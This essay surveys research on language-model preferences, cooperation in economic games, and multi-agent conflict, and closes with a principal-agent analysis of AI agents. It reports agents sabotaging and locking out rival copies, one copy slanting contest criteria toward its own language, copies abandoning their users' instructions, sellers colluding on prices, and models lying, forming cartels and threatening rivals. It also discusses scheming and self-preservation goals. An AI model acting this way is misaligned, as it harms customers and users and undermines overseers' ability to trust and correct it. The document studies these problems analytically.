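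They then fitted a utility function that allows for some noise. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the first about 73% of the time.

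Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with a quarter if answers were random. The larger models' utilities for lotteries also came closer to the average utility of the prizes. When a question left the answer open, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

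Forcing a choice makes a model's preferences look more complete than they may be. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference. It could equally reflect a gap in the model's preferences, since someone with no view on how $3,000 compares with a car would also choose the money if offered $7,000 more. Adding only $10 would be a better test, because it should tip an indifferent model towards the money but might not settle the choice for a model with a gap in its preferences.

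### When the wording changes

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes would alter the rankings. They translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted long stretches of unrelated programming work. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

Changing the permitted answers made much more difference. They had found that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality, and would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again ranked some countries above others. In a separate test with survey questions, changing only the format, such as the order of the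 answer options, often shifted models' answers by more than countries typically differ in human surveys.

The hierarchy seems to be at least partly a product of the forced-choice format. A person who calls two options equal may still lean slightly towards one, and a forced choice can reveal that, but ten to one is more than a slight lean. A model that really valued lives at that rate would be misreporting its view each time it chose the midpoint. Neither experiment observed what the model does when it has to act.

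Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether newer models' preferences stay consistent as the options improve. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a "ladder" for each outcome. One ladder runs from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. They then had the models choose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers the higher steps should choose each step over the alternatives at least as often as it chooses the step below.

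*Incoherent Values?*, the MINT research group's own summary of the work, gives an example in which a model called GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving an alligator from death and each amount of happiness on the happiness ladder. At two of the six steps up the ladder, offering more happiness made the model less likely to choose it.

On average across 16 model configurations, models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time, but kept the whole ladder in order against the fixed alternatives only 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the order most often, at 80.1%, and GPT-5.4 did so 58.6% of the time, both with reasoning switched on, meaning that they worked through intermediate steps before answering. Reversals in the order create the kind of cycle that cost the candidate $60 in the dean's office.

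The test is strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% fails the whole ladder. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 60% of ladders would pass, so the average score could reflect a mostly orderly ranking with local faults. The test is also lenient, because a flat line passes, and Opus 4.6's lines were notably flat. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

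An observer can therefore use some of a model's answers to predict others, which is most of what revealed-preference theorists want from a utility function. The answers don't satisfy the axioms, but most people's choices among eight kinds of goods don't either, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that models have no preferences. The fact that all these choices were hypothetical is a better reason for caution.

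### How models play games

Choices in a game at least have consequences within the game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated two-player games with one another, with simple fixed strategies and with people. The 2023 version of the paper tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

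GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, which amounts to the strategy called grim trigger. In the Battle of the Sexes, it failed to take turns, although with payoffs of 2 and 1, taking turns would earn each player an average of 1.5 per round. Its play changed when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The payoffs were the same, so the failure was probably due in part to how it used its model of the other player.

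Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models. Their one-shot public goods game had four players and a pot that doubled. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back, and each of the others gets 50. Contributing is worthwhile for anyone who puts a weight of more than 1/3 on the others' points, the same threshold as in the network game. Each model played 100 times:

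| Developer | Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Same model, extended thinking | 93% |

Li and Shirado also produced the drop in contributions within a single model, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of two models, which can differ for many reasons. GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96% to 33% when they prompted it to reason through 15 steps. In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while the others contributed theirs.

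Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group that let its members reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.71 and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.39. But even here, more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.28 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high.

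The prompts deliberately set no goal, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that keeps its tokens may be pursuing them, or it may be treating the prompt as a game theory exam question, where the textbook answer is to contribute nothing.

### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models played similarly in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 56%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Differences between the companies that made the models explained more of the variation than differences in model size or reasoning ability.

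The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cheaper models played against one another as well as against fixed strategies, while the most advanced ones faced only fixed strategies, and only once in each setting. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its opponents do. The gap remains, though, if we count only rounds that follow cooperation by the opponent. In those rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

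After a defection, Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time, so a fixed weight on the other player's payoff would describe it badly. In the last of ten rounds, when defection can no longer be punished, it still cooperated 56.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in no last rounds. Gemini therefore behaves like the selfish network user who thinks ahead, while Opus 4.6 is closer to the user who dislikes inequality and trusts the other. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

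*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) tested three more reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their choices depended mainly on the partner's strategy, and the models again differed in the last round. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for both the individual and the group, all three cooperated every time. Reasoning seems to make models more sensitive to the payoffs and to their partner, which lowers cooperation in some games but not in others. The 2025 finding that reasoning models cooperate less therefore doesn't hold as a general rule.

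Small changes in the set-up can also have a large effect on cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (May 2026), Llama 4 Scout almost always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no matter how much of the history it could see. In another of the paper's four games, its cooperation rate was 100%, 0.2% or 99.3%, depending on the length of the history.

A disposition also may not carry over to the next version of a model. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. We would expect habits left by training to differ between developers and between versions. If a company upgrades the model behind its purchasing agent, the agent may negotiate very differently, even with the same instructions.

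### Three copies and three languages

In those games the experimenters set the payoffs, but in ordinary use an agent's payoffs come largely from its task. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) shows this. The researchers gave three copies of one Claude model access to the same program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model they tested.

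The copies soon treated one another's work as deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy shutting the others out or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, and the copies often cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. But Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful.

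It may seem odd that copies of one model should fight at all. But a model's policy takes the instruction as an input, and the instructions were different. If each copy cares only about its assignment, the payoffs look like this:

| Final state of the program | Rust copy | Go copy | TypeScript copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Rust | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In Go | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In TypeScript | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Still in dispute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

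This is not a common-payoff game, because no settled outcome gives all three copies the same utility. It would be one if all three had been told to convert the program to Rust, or if they all ranked outcomes by what the program's owner wanted.

The last row helps explain why some fights never ended. A losing copy gets 0 whether it gives up or carries on, so it has no reason to stop. If each copy also valued a working program in any language at 0.5, losing would be worth 0.5 and an endless dispute still 0. All three would then have a reason to settle, though each would still prefer its own language.

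Missing information was part of the problem too. In many of the episodes that ended well, the copies worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. An honest message at the start might have prevented the sabotage, but the copies would still have disagreed about which language to use. In several episodes, Mythos 5 copies settled this with a contest over which version ran best. The Rust copy looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and so abandoned their users' instructions.

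### Sellers that stopped competing

Anthropic's pricing experiment had nearly the opposite result. Three to eight agents sold goods that each bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

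Selfish foresight is enough to explain this. Suppose three sellers charge 14 and share 30 customers equally, so that each earns 40 per round. A seller who cuts its price to 13 gets all 30 customers and earns 90 that round, but starts a price war that leaves all three sellers with no profit from then on. Keeping the price at 14 earns at least as much on average if the probability of another round is 5/9 or more. The agents were following their instructions, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

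Copies of a model can also act alike because they are similar, without having a shared interest in the result. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which cut their rewards sharply.

### Why agents might help a group

The conflict over languages contrasts with a finding that the evaluation group METR published in August 2026. Agents with separate tasks pooled their work, and some risked their own task for the group. Pooling could be self-interested, since an agent that shares its work may get help in return. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the agents that risked their own task, unless they also expected something in return.

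One explanation is that models are agreeable. Developers train them to do what people ask, and a model may treat a message from another agent like a request from a user. It would then help any agent that asked, without sharing that agent's goal. Anthropic's tests of trust offer some support for this. A model had to make decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. When that source lied most often, Sonnet models made the right decision about 62% of the time and Mythos 5 about 85%. The language experiment is weaker evidence against agreeableness than it seems, because the copies encountered damage to their work before anyone had asked them for anything.

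Another possibility is that models imitate the people in the texts they learned from. Li and Shirado point out that their results resemble a finding that people tend to give more when they decide quickly and less when they reflect. But human writing describes plenty of loyal teammates and plenty of office feuds, so imitation could explain the pooling and the sabotage equally well. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why models that learned from much the same text differ so much in how often they cooperate.

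The remaining explanation is training on shared rewards. If developers reward several agents for a joint result, those agents are playing a common-payoff game during training, and they may keep the habits they learn there when their tasks no longer agree. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson reports that OpenAI believes a related kind of training played an important role in making its agents defer to others. This training teaches agents to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for a coordinating agent. A subagent may learn to care about the group's result or merely to accept assignments from other agents, and which of these it learned would affect its behaviour if the group asked for something that harmed the result.

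There is better evidence that training can make agents harsher. Anderson describes a simulated vending business in which Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, which was built without that training. This is close to an experiment on the cause, though the later model may have differed in other ways.

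Shared rewards seem the most promising explanation for agents that put the group first, because they are a specific cause that a developer could add or remove. So far the public evidence is mainly a developer's view of its own models. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with shared rewards and one without, and give both the same separate tasks. Agreeableness may well contribute too. One could test for it by comparing agents that are asked for help with agents that only see a chance to give it.

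No single style of training avoids the problem. Anderson warns that rewarding agents for a joint result may encourage collusion, rewarding them for their individual share may encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, and training them to compete may encourage conflict.

### Treating agents as employees

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when a principal delegates a task to an agent that has information the principal lacks and may have different goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that this describes systems of language-model agents, whether the principal is a person or a supervising model. Agency loss is the gap between the principal's goal and the actual result.

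It has two classic causes. With hidden information, the agent knows something before the deal that the principal can't see, as when the seller of a used car knows it has a fault. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does after the deal. Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine whose owner sees how much gold the miner finds but not how hard he works. A miner who works hard finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 worth otherwise. If he works less hard, the probability of finding $2,000 worth falls to 1/3.

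Suppose hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $30. A fixed wage gives him no reason to make the effort. A bonus *b* for the better find adds *b*/3 to his expected pay if he works hard, so he will do so if *b* is at least $90. With a $90 bonus, the owner's expected profit, before any fixed wage, rises from $1,000 to $1,440, and he doesn't have to watch the miner.

Rauba and colleagues apply the same two categories to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its principal doesn't share. A model that hides its aims until after its release is like the car seller, and one that misuses its position after release is like the idle miner. How well the analogy works depends on which assumption we look at:

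| Assumption of the classical picture | Language-model agents |
|---|---|
| The agent has information the principal lacks | Holds: each agent sees files and results that its supervisor doesn't |
| Watching everything costs too much | Mostly holds: logs can be complete, but reading them all defeats the point of delegating |
| The agent's goal may differ from the principal's | Holds in some cases, often because of conflicting instructions |
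| The agent maximizes a stable utility function | Fails as an exact description |
| The agent accepts a contract | Unclear: Rauba and colleagues call the notion "ill-defined" here |
| The principal can't rewrite the agent's preferences | Fails for developers, at least in part |
| A reward or penalty will change what the agent does | Holds for points in games, largely untested for real work |

Rauba and colleagues defend the fourth assumption by saying that developers train these models to optimize an objective, so maximization is a more natural assumption for them than for people. But even if training selects a policy because it earned high reward, the policy needn't consistently pursue reward or anything else, and the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found suggest that it often doesn't. A looser version of the assumption may be enough for many purposes, since economists also use it for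 people who break the axioms.

The sixth assumption matters more in practice. The mine owner pays a bonus because he can't make the miner enjoy digging. A developer can retrain a model, and a user can rewrite its instructions, so changing the agent's goals may be easier than rewarding it for acting against them. Rauba and colleagues object that training has not stopped models from acquiring goals such as self-preservation. If retraining is unreliable, there is still a case for other safeguards, but a bonus works only if the agent values something that the principal can give or withhold. It isn't clear what that would be for a language model. Rauba and colleagues leave the design of such incentives to future research.

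The theory's account of information is therefore more useful now than its account of pay. A supervisor can ask what each agent knows that the supervisor doesn't, and which results are worth checking, without determining what the agents want. The three copies in Anthropic's experiment also show that agency loss doesn't require a selfish agent, since the copies that accepted the contest's result failed their users by making a reasonable compromise.

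Even some remedies that don't depend on pay need adjusting. Employers often judge workers by comparing their results with those of colleagues in the same job, and Rauba and colleagues suggest tournaments between agents as one possible mechanism. Such comparisons are informative when workers make different mistakes. When Anthropic asked 30 agents built on the same model to create a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If copies also tend to make the same mistakes, a supervisor comparing their work will see them agree and may not check further.
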